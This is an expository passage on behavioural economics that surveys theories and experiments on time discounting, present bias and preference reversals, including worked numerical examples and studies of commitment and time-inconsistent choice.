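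Waiting a day for 39 cents earns about 36% a year with compounding, compared with 30% for waiting a year. A hyperbolic discounter who refuses the 39 cents should also refuse the extra $140.07 for waiting a year. Every day of the year-long wait comes sooner than the single day in the second question, so she should want more than 39 cents for each day, or more than $142.35 for all 365. Since 54% refused the one-day wait, hyperbolic discounting implies that at least 54% should have refused the year-long wait, but only 45% did.

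Rubinstein calculates that random choices would produce a result at least this strong about 3% of the time, so the evidence is moderate. He explains the result by saying that $467.00 and $467.39 seem so similar that people just take the earlier payment. However, 16 and 17 June 2005 also seem similar, and when both the amounts and the dates are similar, the procedure's second stage doesn't determine the choice. The procedure makes firm predictions only when we can tell independently which amounts and dates people will find similar.

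Adriani and Sonderegger (2014), in *Evolution of similarity judgements in intertemporal choice*, try to explain why distant dates seem alike. They assume that natural selection gives an animal the ability to tell two dates apart only when that ability adds more to fitness than the larger brain it requires takes away. The benefit of telling distant dates apart comes late and so adds little to fitness. As a result, the range of dates that seem the same widens with distance, and a person can tell today from tomorrow but not day 30 from day 31.

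In their model, the patient plan is the mistake. Suppose each day's delay reduces the contribution of food to fitness by 15%. Eleven units tomorrow are then worth 9.35 today, so an animal should take ten units now. It does so when it can tell the dates apart. From a month away it can't, so it chooses the eleven units, then corrects its error later by switching to the ten. The person who misjudged each delay from today made the opposite error, because she was right to plan to wait for the $150 and then mistakenly took the $100. Knowing that a reversal comes from limited thinking therefore does not show which of the two choices was the mistake.

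### Spreading attention over the wait

*Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (Wang, 2026) describes a different kind of limit, in which a person has a fixed amount of attention to spread over every period up to the reward. Each period's share is proportional to e^(u/λ), where u is the utility received in that period and λ measures how hard it is to shift attention. The person values a reward in proportion to the attention it gets.

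Suppose she has no underlying impatience and a single reward comes after T empty periods. An empty period has a utility of zero, so it counts as e^0 = 1, and the weight of the reward is

e^(u/λ) / (e^(u/λ) + T) = 1/(1 + kT), with k = e^(−u/λ).

The discount function is again a hyperbola. A reward ten periods away gets half of the decision-maker's attention if e^(u/λ) is 10, and 91% if it is 100. Since e^(u/λ) rises with the size of the reward, she discounts large rewards less, which is the magnitude effect.

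The model also explains why the wording of options affects choices. In Wang's example, someone is indifferent between £100 today and £120 in 25 weeks. If the first option is reworded as "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks", people tend to prefer the £120, although the payoffs are the same. According to Wang, mentioning the £0 draws some attention away from the £100 and towards the weeks when nothing is paid. Adding "£0 today" to the £120 option makes no difference, because a person thinking about the £120 has already spread her attention over the wait.

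When the person also starts with less attention for later periods, delaying both rewards can make her less patient. Suppose this starting attention falls by a quarter each period. A reward with u/λ = 5 after one period is worth 4.96 to her, and one with u/λ = 5.5 after seven periods is worth 4.97, so she narrowly prefers to wait. If both rewards are delayed by ten more periods, their values are 3.10 and 1.74, and she clearly prefers the sooner one. She would therefore switch towards waiting as the rewards came closer, the opposite of present bias. Experiments have found people who become less patient when both delays grow, but Wang's condition for when this happens is a new prediction.

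Attention can also disrupt a spending plan. In one of Wang's simulations, a person who starts each period with her original pattern of attention plans to spend 24.76 in the next period and spends 24.74. If she instead carries over the pattern from her last plan, she spends more than she planned. Because she planned to spend a lot in the next period, she already gives it extra attention when it arrives, and then gives it even more.

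Wang's paper is theoretical and does not test these explanations against each other. Like any discount function, the model also can't explain the circular choices that come from misjudging intervals.

### Money and consumption

Some economists doubt that choices about money reveal time preferences, even when people choose carefully, because a person can receive money on one date and spend it on another. Someone who can borrow at 10% a year should prefer $110 in a month to $100 now, however impatient she is, because she can borrow $100 today, repay about $101 in a month and keep the other $9. Her choice would then depend on her terms for borrowing and saving, not on when she wants to consume.

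*Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, an earlier version of the research by Enke and colleagues, reports one reply, which is that people consider each choice in isolation and don't think about borrowing or saving. Measures of discounting based on money also predict savings, exercise and misconduct at school. This doesn't settle what they measure, because people who struggle to value a delayed payment in an experiment may struggle in the same way when they plan their finances.

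The objection doesn't affect the results of the shrinking task, because all the payments in that task are immediate. But if choices about money never measured people's preferences over consumption, then mistakes in those choices are weak evidence about whether people have present bias when they eat, smoke or put off work.

The UberEats vouchers come closer to consumption. Each was valid for only seven days, so people couldn't save it for later. The hyperbolic pattern was again stronger in decisions made with some doubt, where the estimated β was 0.85, compared with 0.95 in those made without. But a voucher still frees up money that its owner would have spent on food, so it is partly a cash payment.

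Enke and colleagues suggest that choices about consumption may be just as hard to work out, but they did not test this. The difficulty surely varies, since deciding how much to save for retirement requires at least as much calculation as valuing $50 in a year, while deciding whether to eat a dessert in front of you requires very little. Experiments that ask people when they would rather do tedious work are a more direct way to study such temptations.

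## Reversals that a fully consistent agent would also show

An agent with stable preferences and faultless reasoning can still appear to reverse its choices. Some promised rewards never arrive, tastes vary from day to day, and waiting can reveal how much longer the wait will be. The agent allows for all of this when it plans, but an observer who records only its choices may think it has abandoned its plan.

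### A reward that may disappear

An agent may discount a delayed reward because it could be lost before it arrives. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of another animal raiding a food store and a debtor defaulting on a loan. The hazard rate λ is the probability per unit of time that a reward disappears, given that it has lasted so far. If λ is constant and known, the reward survives a delay of t with probability e^(−λt). An agent that cares only about the expected reward then discounts exponentially, with discount factor δ = e^(−λ), even if it doesn't mind waiting.

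Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered an agent that knows the hazard is constant but doesn't know how high it is. Suppose its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which has the density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). To find the chance that the reward survives, the agent averages e^(−λt) over every possible hazard:

D(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt).

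This is the hyperbolic discount function. Its discount rate falls with delay because a reward that has lasted a long time probably faces a low hazard. If the agent's beliefs about the hazard instead follow a gamma distribution, which includes the exponential as a special case, the same calculation gives the two-parameter hyperbola that Cueva tested.

Suppose k is 1 per day. A person thinks there is an even chance that $110 promised for tomorrow will arrive, so she takes $100 today. If both payments are thirty days further off, she plans to wait for the $110, as any hyperbolic discounter with the same k would.

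The offer's survival to day 30 is evidence of a low hazard. Bayes' rule multiplies her original density by e^(−30λ), the chance of surviving that long. The result is another exponential distribution, with a mean of 1/31 per day instead of 1. She now thinks the $110 has a 31/32 chance of lasting one more day, so it is worth $106.56 to her and she waits as planned.

The order of any other two rewards also stays the same. After the offer has survived for s days, her discount function for a further delay of t days is (1+ks)/(1+k(s+t)), which equals D(s+t)/D(s). Both rewards therefore rise in value by the same factor, 1/D(s). In Halevy's terms, she violates stationarity and time invariance but is time consistent, as some of his subjects were.

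Dasgupta and Maskin argue in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that the offer's survival should make her even more determined to keep to her plan, because she now thinks the hazard is lower. But she had already allowed for this when she made the plan, since her choice between the two payments matters only if the offer lasts until day 30.

Uncertain risk can therefore explain why a person's discount rate falls across choices made in one sitting, but not why she later breaks her plan. If she forgot to update her beliefs and still used a k of 1 on day 30, she would take the $100, but the cause would be bounded rationality.

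Another difficulty is that the risk would have to be very large. Few people would believe that a university's promise has an even chance of failing by tomorrow. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, note that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates only a tenth to a hundredth as high as those observed in people and animals. According to *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, Sozou's explanation assumes that people's estimates of the chance of payment fall hyperbolically with delay, and that they value a reward at its size times that chance. This doesn't account for someone who is sure of being paid but still wants the money sooner.

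A consistent agent can change plans after learning something beyond the fact that an offer still stands. For example, a person who discovers that the payer is unusually reliable may become willing to wait. *An Investigation of Time Inconsistency* presents four studies showing that people can plan to take the smaller-sooner reward, then wait for the larger-later one once the smaller is available. Growing trust in the payer could produce this pattern, but so could a change in preferences.

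### Learning from the wait itself

Sozou's calculation also applies to good news that has not yet arrived. Suppose a caller is on hold, and an operator will answer at a constant but unknown rate. If her beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 per minute, she initially thinks there is an even chance of an answer within one minute. After five minutes without an answer, she thinks the rate is probably low, and that there is an even chance of an answer within the next six minutes. After s minutes, she thinks there is an even chance of an answer within the next s + 1 minutes.

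Suppose a caller on hold thinks it worth waiting only while she has at least an even chance of an answer in the next five minutes. If the chance falls below that after four minutes, she hangs up, as she would have planned from the start, though an observer might conclude that she ran out of patience. The psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable have argued that people who start waiting for a delayed reward and then give up may be acting consistently in the same way.

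Whether giving up makes sense depends on what the person believes about the delay. Someone waiting for a bus that runs every ten minutes should become more willing to stay as time passes, because the bus must be getting closer.

Dasgupta and Maskin show how waiting can also reverse a choice between two rewards. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later. Either bush may ripen early, and crows may eat the fruit first.

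To put numbers on this, suppose the raspberries are worth 75 and due to ripen in 4 hours, and the blackberries are worth 100 and due in 10. Before it is due, each bush has a probability of 0.08 of ripening in any given hour, as judged at the start. The hazard rate for the crows is 0.1 per hour. If neither bush has ripened and no crows have come, the expected values are:

| Hours passed | Raspberries | Blackberries |
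|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0 | 57.9 |
| 2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 69.2 |

The bird starts with the blackberries and switches to the raspberries after about 2.2 hours. Either bush might ripen early, which is part of its appeal, but that chance shrinks with every hour without ripe fruit. The blackberries lose more appeal because they are worth more. The bird gains by switching, and it could have planned this from the start. If the raspberries were the only fruit that could ripen early, waiting would not make them more attractive relative to the blackberries.

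This reasoning doesn't apply when an experimenter fixes both dates, since nobody learns anything new when a payment due on day 31 hasn't arrived by day 20. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals urges suited to uncertain timing, and that these urges persist when the timing is certain. If so, an animal that switches its choice in a laboratory may be making a mistake. In such cases, their theory explains how inconsistent preferences might have evolved, but doesn't show that the animal is consistent.

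### Rewards that grow

Tannira and Bettencourt derive several apparent anomalies from the way rewards and risks change over time. Their rule is to wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate and collect when the two are equal. Suppose a reward starts from nothing and grows by the same amount each day, and the discount rate is a constant 5% a day. After τ days, the reward's growth rate is 1/τ per day, so the best time to collect it is day 20. The agent waits on day 5, but collects immediately if its first chance comes on day 25.

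Tannira and Bettencourt describe the switch from waiting to collecting as a preference reversal, but the agent has followed a single plan. Its ranking of rewards with fixed amounts and dates has not changed. An observer would infer a changing discount rate only by overlooking how the reward grows. That mistake is a real risk with crops or investments, but it doesn't explain choices between $100 and $110 on fixed dates.

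They also use dread to explain why people seem to discount losses less than gains. Suppose someone discounts at 5% a day, and each day of waiting for a loss causes her dread equivalent to 2.5% of the loss. Over short delays, she seems to discount the loss at only 2.5% a day. If the dread is equivalent to 7.5% a day instead, she would rather take the loss immediately.

### Tastes that vary from day to day

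Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked people to choose between a healthy and an unhealthy snack a week in advance, then unexpectedly let them choose again on the day. About 50% picked the healthy snack in advance, but only about 20% did so on the day, and far more people switched to the unhealthy snack than to the healthy one. Researchers often cite this as an example of a preference reversal.

Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, argue that interpreting such results as time inconsistency requires stronger assumptions than researchers had realized. Suppose that on 80% of days a person prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility. On the other 20% she feels overly full and prefers the healthy one by 5. If she has to choose before knowing how she will feel, the healthy snack is better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 on average, so she chooses it.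 When the day comes, she switches 80% of the time. Her preferences are consistent because she always knew that she would probably want the unhealthy snack, and that choosing it in advance carried a 20% risk of a very unpleasant meal.

To match the experiment, Strack and Taubinsky suppose that 38% of people choose without knowing how they will feel, while the other 62% already know. All of the first group and a fifth of the second choose the healthy snack in advance, which makes about 50%. On the day, only the 20% who feel gorged choose it. About 30% of people switch, all of them to the unhealthy snack. (Strack and Taubinsky say that 38% switch, but a fifth of the uninformed group feel gorged and keep the healthy snack.)

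Random changes of taste need not cancel out, although Dean expects them to in his lecture slides. In the snack example, they don't cancel out because cravings for healthy food are rare but strong, but the same can happen when the changes are symmetric. Suppose that half the population values the healthy snack more than the unhealthy one by 1 on average, and that each day this difference is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower than its average. These people always plan to eat the healthy snack but switch half the time. If everyone else always prefers the unhealthy one, 50% choose the healthy snack in advance and 25% choose it on the day.

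Some evidence suggests that tastes do vary this much. Read and van Leeuwen found that how full people were strongly affected what they chose. In another food experiment, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger measured people's tendency to switch towards unhealthy food on two occasions, and the results correlated at only 0.2 to 0.33. Strack and Taubinsky square these correlations and conclude that stable differences between people explain 4% to 11% of the variation. If the two measurements were equally noisy, the correlation itself would be the stable share, or 20% to 33%. Either way, most of the variation comes from something else, which could be changing tastes, new information or mistakes.

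### Patience that varies from day to day

A person's patience, like her appetite, can vary over time. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, a borrower draws a new discount factor each period and plans what to do for every possible draw. Her preferences are time consistent because she agrees in advance with what she will choose after each draw.

For example, suppose her daily discount factor on day 30 is equally likely to be 0.97 or 0.87. If she has to choose on day 0 between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, she uses the average, 0.92. The $110 is then worth $101.20 in day-30 money, so she chooses it. But if her discount factor turns out to be 0.87, she values the $110 at $95.70 and would rather have the $100.

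She therefore prefers to leave the choice open, which is worth $103.35 on average. She would pay to keep the option of taking the $100, which a sophisticated agent with present bias might pay to remove. The demand for flexibility that Casari and Dragone observed fits her better than it fits that agent, though people with present bias may also want flexibility if their circumstances are uncertain.

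The borrower may also overestimate how patient she will be. If she is certain she will be patient but always turns out to be impatient, she behaves like a fully naive quasi-hyperbolic agent. If she thinks there is even a small chance that she will be impatient, one impatient day doesn't prove her wrong. She still follows her plan for each draw, but she is consistent in a weaker sense than the people in Strack and Taubinsky's examples, who know the true probabilities.

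Whether reversals come from present bias or from varying patience affects how economists judge credit contracts. In models with present bias, people borrow too much and repay too late. In models where patience varies but preferences are consistent, similar contracts can make people consume too late, and regulation can't make borrowers better off if their beliefs are correct.

### What choices would refute consistency

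Strack and Taubinsky's main theorem describes the choices no time-consistent person could make. They define a time-consistent person as having a single utility for each option in each state, such as hungry or gorged. She knows how likely each state is and ranks the options in advance by expected utility. They also assume that the analyst knows exactly how often she will have each ranking on the day, which no real experiment could reveal.

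The theorem applies to options that lie along a line, such as how much of a job to do this week. The person's rankings on the day must have no ties and be single-peaked, meaning that an option between two others is never the worst of the three. The analyst must also know the complete ranking she makes in advance. Under these conditions, her choices refute time consistency only if she ranks some pair of options one way in advance and the opposite way on the day *every time*.

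A choice between two snacks always meets the single-peak condition because there is no middle option. Someone who plans to eat the healthy snack and switches on 99% of days could therefore be consistent, but only if her preference for the healthy snack on the days she keeps to her plan is more than 99 times as strong as her preference for the unhealthy one on the days she switches. Her choices can't rule this out because they show which snack she prefers but not how strongly. Such a ratio is much less believable than the five to one in the earlier example, though, so very frequent switching is still evidence against consistency.

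Suppose someone plans to do half of a job this week. Her choices rule out time-consistent preferences if she always ends up doing less than half, but not if she sometimes does more. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this kind whose data meet their standard for ruling out consistency.

If the analyst knows only part of the advance ranking, a cycle can also show that a person is inconsistent. Suppose that in advance she prefers A to B and C to D, and that on the day she always prefers B to C and D to A. The analyst sees no single pair reversed, but a ranking that held at both times would have to place A above itself.

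When the options don't lie along a line, as with several different meals, combinations of options can provide a further test. Strack and Taubinsky give an example of preferences over six options that no consistent person could have, even though no pair is reversed in every state. In advance, the person would rather draw at random from one set of three than from the other three. On the day, she prefers the other draw in every state, however strong her preferences are.

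Refuting consistency in this sense would not prove that preferences change over time. A person who is too optimistic about how busy she will be, or who has to make an effort to resist temptation, can also fail the test. Most data cannot rule out time-inconsistent preferences either. Strack and Taubinsky point out in an earlier version of the paper that such preferences could be the reason if a person's ranking on even one day differs from the one she gave in advance.

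They still think such experiments provide some evidence. In most studies the switches favour the more immediately gratifying option, and they doubt that this is a coincidence. Changing tastes could explain any one of these results, but to explain them all, tastes would have to change in the same direction for snacks, films and work.

### When inconsistency can be measured

Researchers often want to estimate the present-bias parameter β as well as detect inconsistency. Strack and Taubinsky show that the estimate can depend entirely on what people learn between the two choices. Suppose someone plans to divide a budget equally between two months. When the first month arrives, she is equally likely to spend 5/7 or 1/3 of it then. She has logarithmic utility and δ = 1, and on average she expects spending to be equally valuable in both months. At least three explanations fit her choices exactly.

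| What she learns at the start of month one | Value of spending when she spends 5/7 | Value when she spends 1/3 | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| How useful money is this month | 5/3 now, 1 later | 1/3 now, 1 later | 2/3 |
| How useful it will be next month | 1 now, 1/3 later | 1 now, 5/3 later | 1.2 |
| Something about both months | 1.25 now, 0.5 later | 0.75 now, 1.5 later | 1 |

The same choices could therefore come from someone with strong present bias, someone who puts extra weight on the future, or someone with neither bias. In a similar example about dividing work, fourteen sets of assumptions give values of β from 0.15 to 8.17.

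We can tell whether a reversal is inconsistent by measuring how strongly people prefer each option, using something whose value doesn't change between the two choices. Suppose a person would give up $1 of later income in advance to get a healthy snack instead of an unhealthy one. On the day, she would give up $1 for the unhealthy snack 80% of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20% of the time. The healthy snack is then worth only 20 cents more to her on average, so her preferences are inconsistent. A consistent person would have given up at most 20 cents in advance.

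This method requires that the value of the money doesn't depend on which snack she gets, and that the analyst can find the amount at which she is indifferent. The analyst also has to know how the value of money rises with the amount, which is easiest for small sums because the value is roughly proportional. Finally, nothing she learns between the two choices must change what the money is worth to her. This is most plausible if the choices are close together and the money comes much later, and less plausible for large sums when people's finances may change in the meantime.

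Strack and Taubinsky argue that an experiment by Augenblick and Rabin (2019) comes close to meeting these conditions. Participants decided how much tedious work to do for various amounts of later pay. If β is 0.8, a person should want 25% more pay for the same work when she decides right before doing it than when she decides in advance.

If tastes instead affect the value of both options, the data give only a range for β, from the lowest individual estimate to the highest. In an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), where people divided work between two dates, that range is 0.66 to 1.12, even after excluding the most extreme fifth of estimates.

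The condition that later money must keep the same value fails when patience varies. Suppose that a task costs someone 10 units of effort, and that on the day of the task she is equally likely to count later money at full or half value. She would then want either 10 or 20 units of pay, or 15 on average. In advance, she would expect to count money at three-quarters of its value, so she would want 13.3. An analyst would estimate her β at 0.89, even though she is time-consistent. The error is much smaller when patience varies less. If she counted later money at either 0.97 or 0.87 of its value, the estimate would be above 0.99.

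## Experiments that try to tell the causes apart

To find out why people abandon their plans, an experimenter needs to observe something that would differ depending on the cause. The table shows what to expect from each of five causes acting alone.

| Cause | As the rewards approach | Pays for commitment | Thinking longer | Practice | Tasks without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive present bias | switches to the sooner reward | no | no change | no change in impatience, but may learn to want commitment | no distortion |
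| Sophisticated present bias | same switch, unless she has prevented it | sometimes | no change | no change | no distortion |
| Noisy foresight | switches more often to the sooner reward than to the later one | no | more patience | more patience | no distortion |
| Calculation error | switches if she misjudges delays from today, but not if she misjudges intervals | no | smaller distortion | smaller distortion | same distortion as with delay |
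| Taste shocks | can switch either way | no, but may pay for flexibility | no change | no change | no distortion |

Naive present bias and noisy foresight both make people switch to the sooner reward on average, and neither gives them a reason to pay for commitment. Offering a free commitment could in principle tell the two apart, because a naive person would not mind it and the agent with noisy foresight in Gabaix and Laibson's model would refuse it. Otherwise, the experimenter has to vary how long people think or how much practice they have.

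Strack and Taubinsky's theorem implies that taste shocks can also produce switches that mostly go one way. Of the five causes, only calculation error predicts the results Enke and colleagues got with shrinking payments that involved no delay.

### The same choice on two dates

Halevy put the three questions from the $100 and $110 example to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students came to weekly tutorials anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. In week 0, they chose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and then between the same amounts with both payments delayed by four weeks. In week 4, they chose again between $100 immediately and the same amounts a week later. Halevy paid a few students in each tutorial according to these choices and the rest according to similar choices with $10 instead of $100.

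Each set of choices showed how much a student required in return for waiting a week. Comparing the three amounts in pairs showed whether her choices satisfied stationarity, time consistency and time invariance.

In Halevy's first experiment, a coin toss determined whether students were paid for their earlier or later choice between payments in weeks 4 and 5. Students knew this, so some might have given the same answer twice to reduce their risk. In a second experiment, Halevy therefore paid only for the later choice and did not tell students in advance that they would choose again. He analysed 117 students in the first experiment and 59 in the second.

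| Properties satisfied | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Time consistency only | 13% | 5% |
| Stationarity only | 21% | 20% |
| Time invariance only | 10% | 10% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

A person with present bias and an unchanging β should satisfy only time invariance. Only 18 of the 176 students did, of whom eight were less patient about immediate rewards than about distant ones and ten were more patient.

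This classification requires exact agreement, so a student whose answers varied by a dollar could be put in the wrong row. When Halevy treated answers within a dollar of each other as equal, the share of time-consistent students rose from 48% to 60% in the first experiment and from 42% to 56% in the second. The number of students showing the pattern that an unchanging present bias predicts stayed at eight.

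The students who satisfied only stationarity are harder to explain by hyperbolic discounting. Their answers in week 0 gave no sign of a falling discount rate, yet they changed their minds later. Halevy concludes that about half of the students with time-inconsistent choices had stationary preferences. In the first experiment, the share was 41% when answers had to match exactly and 51% when they could differ by up to a dollar. In the second, the shares were 35% and 38%.

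Students who changed their minds became less patient more often than they became more patient, by 37 to 24 in the first experiment and 22 to 12 in the second. Either result alone could plausibly be due to chance, but across both experiments 59 of these 95 students became less patient, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

A need for cash could explain part of this tendency. In the first experiment, 25 students took an immediate $100 over every later amount in at least one session. They included 18 of the 37 students who became less patient. Only four of the 25 satisfied time invariance, so whatever made the others impatient had usually changed between sessions. Running out of money could cause such a change, but an unchanging present bias would not.

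Halevy inferred the need for cash from the choices themselves, so this explanation is tentative. It also leaves many reversals unexplained. Among the other 92 students, 15 still satisfied stationarity but not time consistency.

Halevy's results rule out an unchanging present bias as the main cause of reversals among the students he tested. The results can't separate changes in patience from careless answers or changing financial needs.

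### Present bias over money and work

Being short of cash shouldn't affect when someone does a tedious task if the pay comes later and is the same either way. In *Working Over Time* (2013 working paper, published in 2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger studied the same people's choices about work and money.

Over seven weeks, students at Berkeley transcribed blurry Greek letters and completed rows in Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. In week 1, the students divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. Each extra task in week 2 saved them between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3, depending on the exchange rate. In week 2, they divided the tasks again, with the week 2 share due that day. Everyone who finished the experiment received $100 in week 7, so the timing of the work did not affect their pay.

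The 80 students in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when planning in week 1, but 24.1 when week 2 arrived. Augenblick and colleagues estimated a β of 0.89 for work. For cash paid in the laboratory, the estimate was 0.97 or 0.99, depending on which delays the analysis included.

Among the 75 students with both measures, present bias over money did not predict present bias over work (the correlation was −0.05). The two measures may reflect different things, but the estimates for individuals were also noisy. In the same experiment, 29% of students appeared to put extra weight on the future when they made choices about work.

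Halevy objected that students made the two decisions under different conditions. They made their plans in the laboratory but revised them online, and the plans had only a 10% chance of counting, while the revisions had a 90% chance. People may promise more work when they probably won't have to do it. According to Halevy, a replication with equal probabilities found a significant difference between plans and revisions only at high exchange rates.

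Reddinger (2025) tested the effect of risk directly. Workers chose how to divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and again just before the work started. Present bias was far greater when the immediate choice was certain to count. Halevy was right that the probabilities matter, but this result suggests that random payment can hide present bias, so the earlier experiment may have underestimated it.

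Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. All came from experiments in which people divided money or work between two dates at various exchange rates.

| Source of estimate | β for money | β for work |
|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 0.97–0.99 | 0.89 |
| Imai and colleagues, average | 0.98–0.99 | 0.88–0.91 |
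| Imai and colleagues, corrected for selective reporting | 0.99–1.00 | 0.90–0.99 |

The averages are ranges because Imai and colleagues combined the studies in two ways. They also found that estimated present bias tended to be larger in less precise studies, as would happen if researchers were less likely to report results that did not show it. Two methods of correcting for this give a β of 0.90 to 0.93 for work. A third, which extrapolates to a study with no sampling error, gives 0.99, which is not significantly different from 1.

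This analysis includes only 24 estimates for work, from nine studies. They suggest that present bias is stronger for work than for money, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Small delays may also hide present bias over money. Imai and colleagues found more present bias when "immediate" payments came by the end of the session than when they came later the same day. They also cite an experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours greatly reduced present bias over work. A β near 1 can therefore mean that the earlier reward was not immediate enough.

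### What people expect to choose

*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) examines whether people foresee changing their minds about work. In the experiment, 100 participants decided how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, both immediately and on future dates. They also predicted their later choices.

Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date. Augenblick and Rabin estimated a β of 0.83.

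The drop was similar for every future date, so it fits the single step in quasi-hyperbolic discounting better than a gradual hyperbola. It also counts against versions of noisy foresight in which the noise grows steadily with delay, but noise that is zero now and equal at all future dates could produce the same result.

Participants mostly failed to predict the drop. A draft of the same paper estimates that they understood 9–18% of their present bias. Someone with a true β of 0.83 would expect to act as if it were 0.97 or 0.98. This is strong evidence against full sophistication, but noisy foresight can also make people mispredict their choices.

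The draft also reports projection bias, the tendency to expect one's present feelings to last. This bias changed the number of tasks people wanted to do by 4–12%, so it may have mattered about as much as present bias. If people are fresh when they plan and tired when they choose again, an analyst may mistake the effect of tiredness for a time preference. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger tried to prevent this by making everyone complete ten tasks of each kind before every decision.

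Zhang (2021), in *Times Are Changing*, tested how large this error can be by randomly varying the state in which people made choices about work while keeping the delays the same. The state affected choices more than time discounting did, and the estimated time preference for the same delay differed by up to 44% depending on the state. Time preference alone can't explain this difference, but the result doesn't rule out present bias, because a person can be present-biased in every state.

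People may also be too optimistic about the work, or about how much time they will have for it. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Breig, Gibson and Shrader tested this by giving people information about their past choices. Present bias and optimism predict different responses. The results ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency, but fit optimism. Optimism could also help explain why few people choose commitment, since optimists don't expect to need it. Breig and colleagues suggest that showing people their past choices could reduce procrastination.

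### Who chooses commitment

In week 4 of the *Working Over Time* experiment, Augenblick and colleagues let students commit to their advance plan by raising from 10% to 90% the chance that it would count.

When commitment was free, 47 of the 80 students chose it. When it cost 25 cents, 91% preferred to stay flexible, and when staying flexible cost 25 cents, 90% preferred commitment. Most students therefore had at best a weak preference either way. If all 80 had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as 47 to 33 would occur about 15% of the time.

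However, the students who chose commitment were not a random group. Three weeks after first planning their work, they had reason to know how well they kept to a plan. When week 2 arrived, they had reduced their tasks for the day by an average of 3.6, compared with 0.9 for the other students. Some awareness of present bias would produce this difference.

The students' refusal to pay is weak evidence that they were unaware of their bias. The commitment would have stopped them from postponing about three minutes of work, and even someone who fully understands her bias might not pay 25 cents for that.

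The share of people who choose commitment outside the laboratory varies widely. Halevy cites studies in which 35% of workers chose a commitment pay scheme and 11% of smokers opened a savings account designed to help them quit. In another study, people whose hypothetical choices showed present bias were more likely to open a commitment savings account.

But people can also accept a commitment contract by mistake. Suppose that a contract would leave everyone $2 worse off, and that people's estimates of its value have random errors with a standard deviation of $4. About 31% would think the contract was worth having and accept it.

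One way to detect whether people accept commitment contracts by mistake is to offer them the opposite contract as well. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer, Stehr and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 gym members some contracts that penalised them for going to the gym too little and others that penalised them for going too much. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, which someone who wants help to exercise more has no reason to do.

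Carrera and colleagues found little relation between accepting a contract and their separate measures of time inconsistency. Making people more aware of their time inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. People who turned the contracts down may still have had a self-control problem, since someone who realises that she will probably miss her target has a good reason to refuse a penalty. Take-up alone therefore can't show how many people are sophisticated. The contracts still made people exercise more, so even a commitment that someone accepts by mistake can change her behaviour.

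People who expect their tastes or circumstances to change should want flexibility rather than commitment. Casari and Dragone tested this by asking people to choose whether to listen to twenty minutes of annoying noise immediately, in two weeks or in four weeks. Participants could also bid for the right to change their minds after two weeks.

If people were simply impatient, with or without present bias, they would postpone the noise for as long as possible and so have no reason to change their minds. But only 11 of 161 people ranked the dates from latest to earliest, and about two-thirds wanted to hear the noise immediately. Reversals were also common. Casari and Dragone measured demand for flexibility in 114 people, and 44 of them wanted the right to change their ranking.

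In Casari and Dragone's experiment, dread can explain why people wanted to get an unpleasant noise over with, but dread that didn't change wouldn't make them change their minds about when to hear it. Casari and Dragone think uncertainty about future utility probably played a substantial role, but their results don't show whether people's tastes changed or they learned something new.

### Time to think and practice

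If people are impatient because they forecast or calculate badly, more thought should make them more patient. Gabaix and Laibson describe an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova in which people divided work between the present and a later date. Some had to decide immediately, while others had an hour to think first.

Participants who had to wait an hour before choosing were more patient, and their measured discount factor was 16 percentage points higher. (Gabaix and Laibson write that their discount *rate* was higher, but this would mean less patience.) The extra time had little effect on decisions unrelated to the division of work. Among those who waited, people who could process more information were more patient.

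An unchanging β can't explain why people become more patient after an hour's thought. Better forecasting can, and the effect was mostly limited to the work decision, which suggests that people were thinking about that work specifically. But the hour may also have weakened the temptation to put the work off. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving people something else to do for the hour, so that they had time to calm down but not to think about the work.

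Evidence from distraction is similarly ambiguous. Gabaix and Laibson cite studies in which people became more impatient while doing another mental task or after drinking alcohol. Either can make it harder to imagine the future and to resist temptation, so the studies fit both noisy foresight and Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of costly self-control.

Research has found that people become more patient when they imagine a future reward. Gabaix and Laibson also cite interventions that benefited people economically by helping them picture the future accurately. These findings support the idea that poor foresight contributes to impatience, although vivid images may also make later rewards more tempting without improving people's forecasts.

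Practice should also help if it improves people's forecasts. Gabaix and Laibson report that Bisin and Hyndman (2019) found less procrastination among people with more experience of the task. But Bisin and Hyndman warn that postponing work can be sensible when work is harder at some times than others and a better time may come. Someone who has learned when the work is easiest may therefore delay less without having become more patient.

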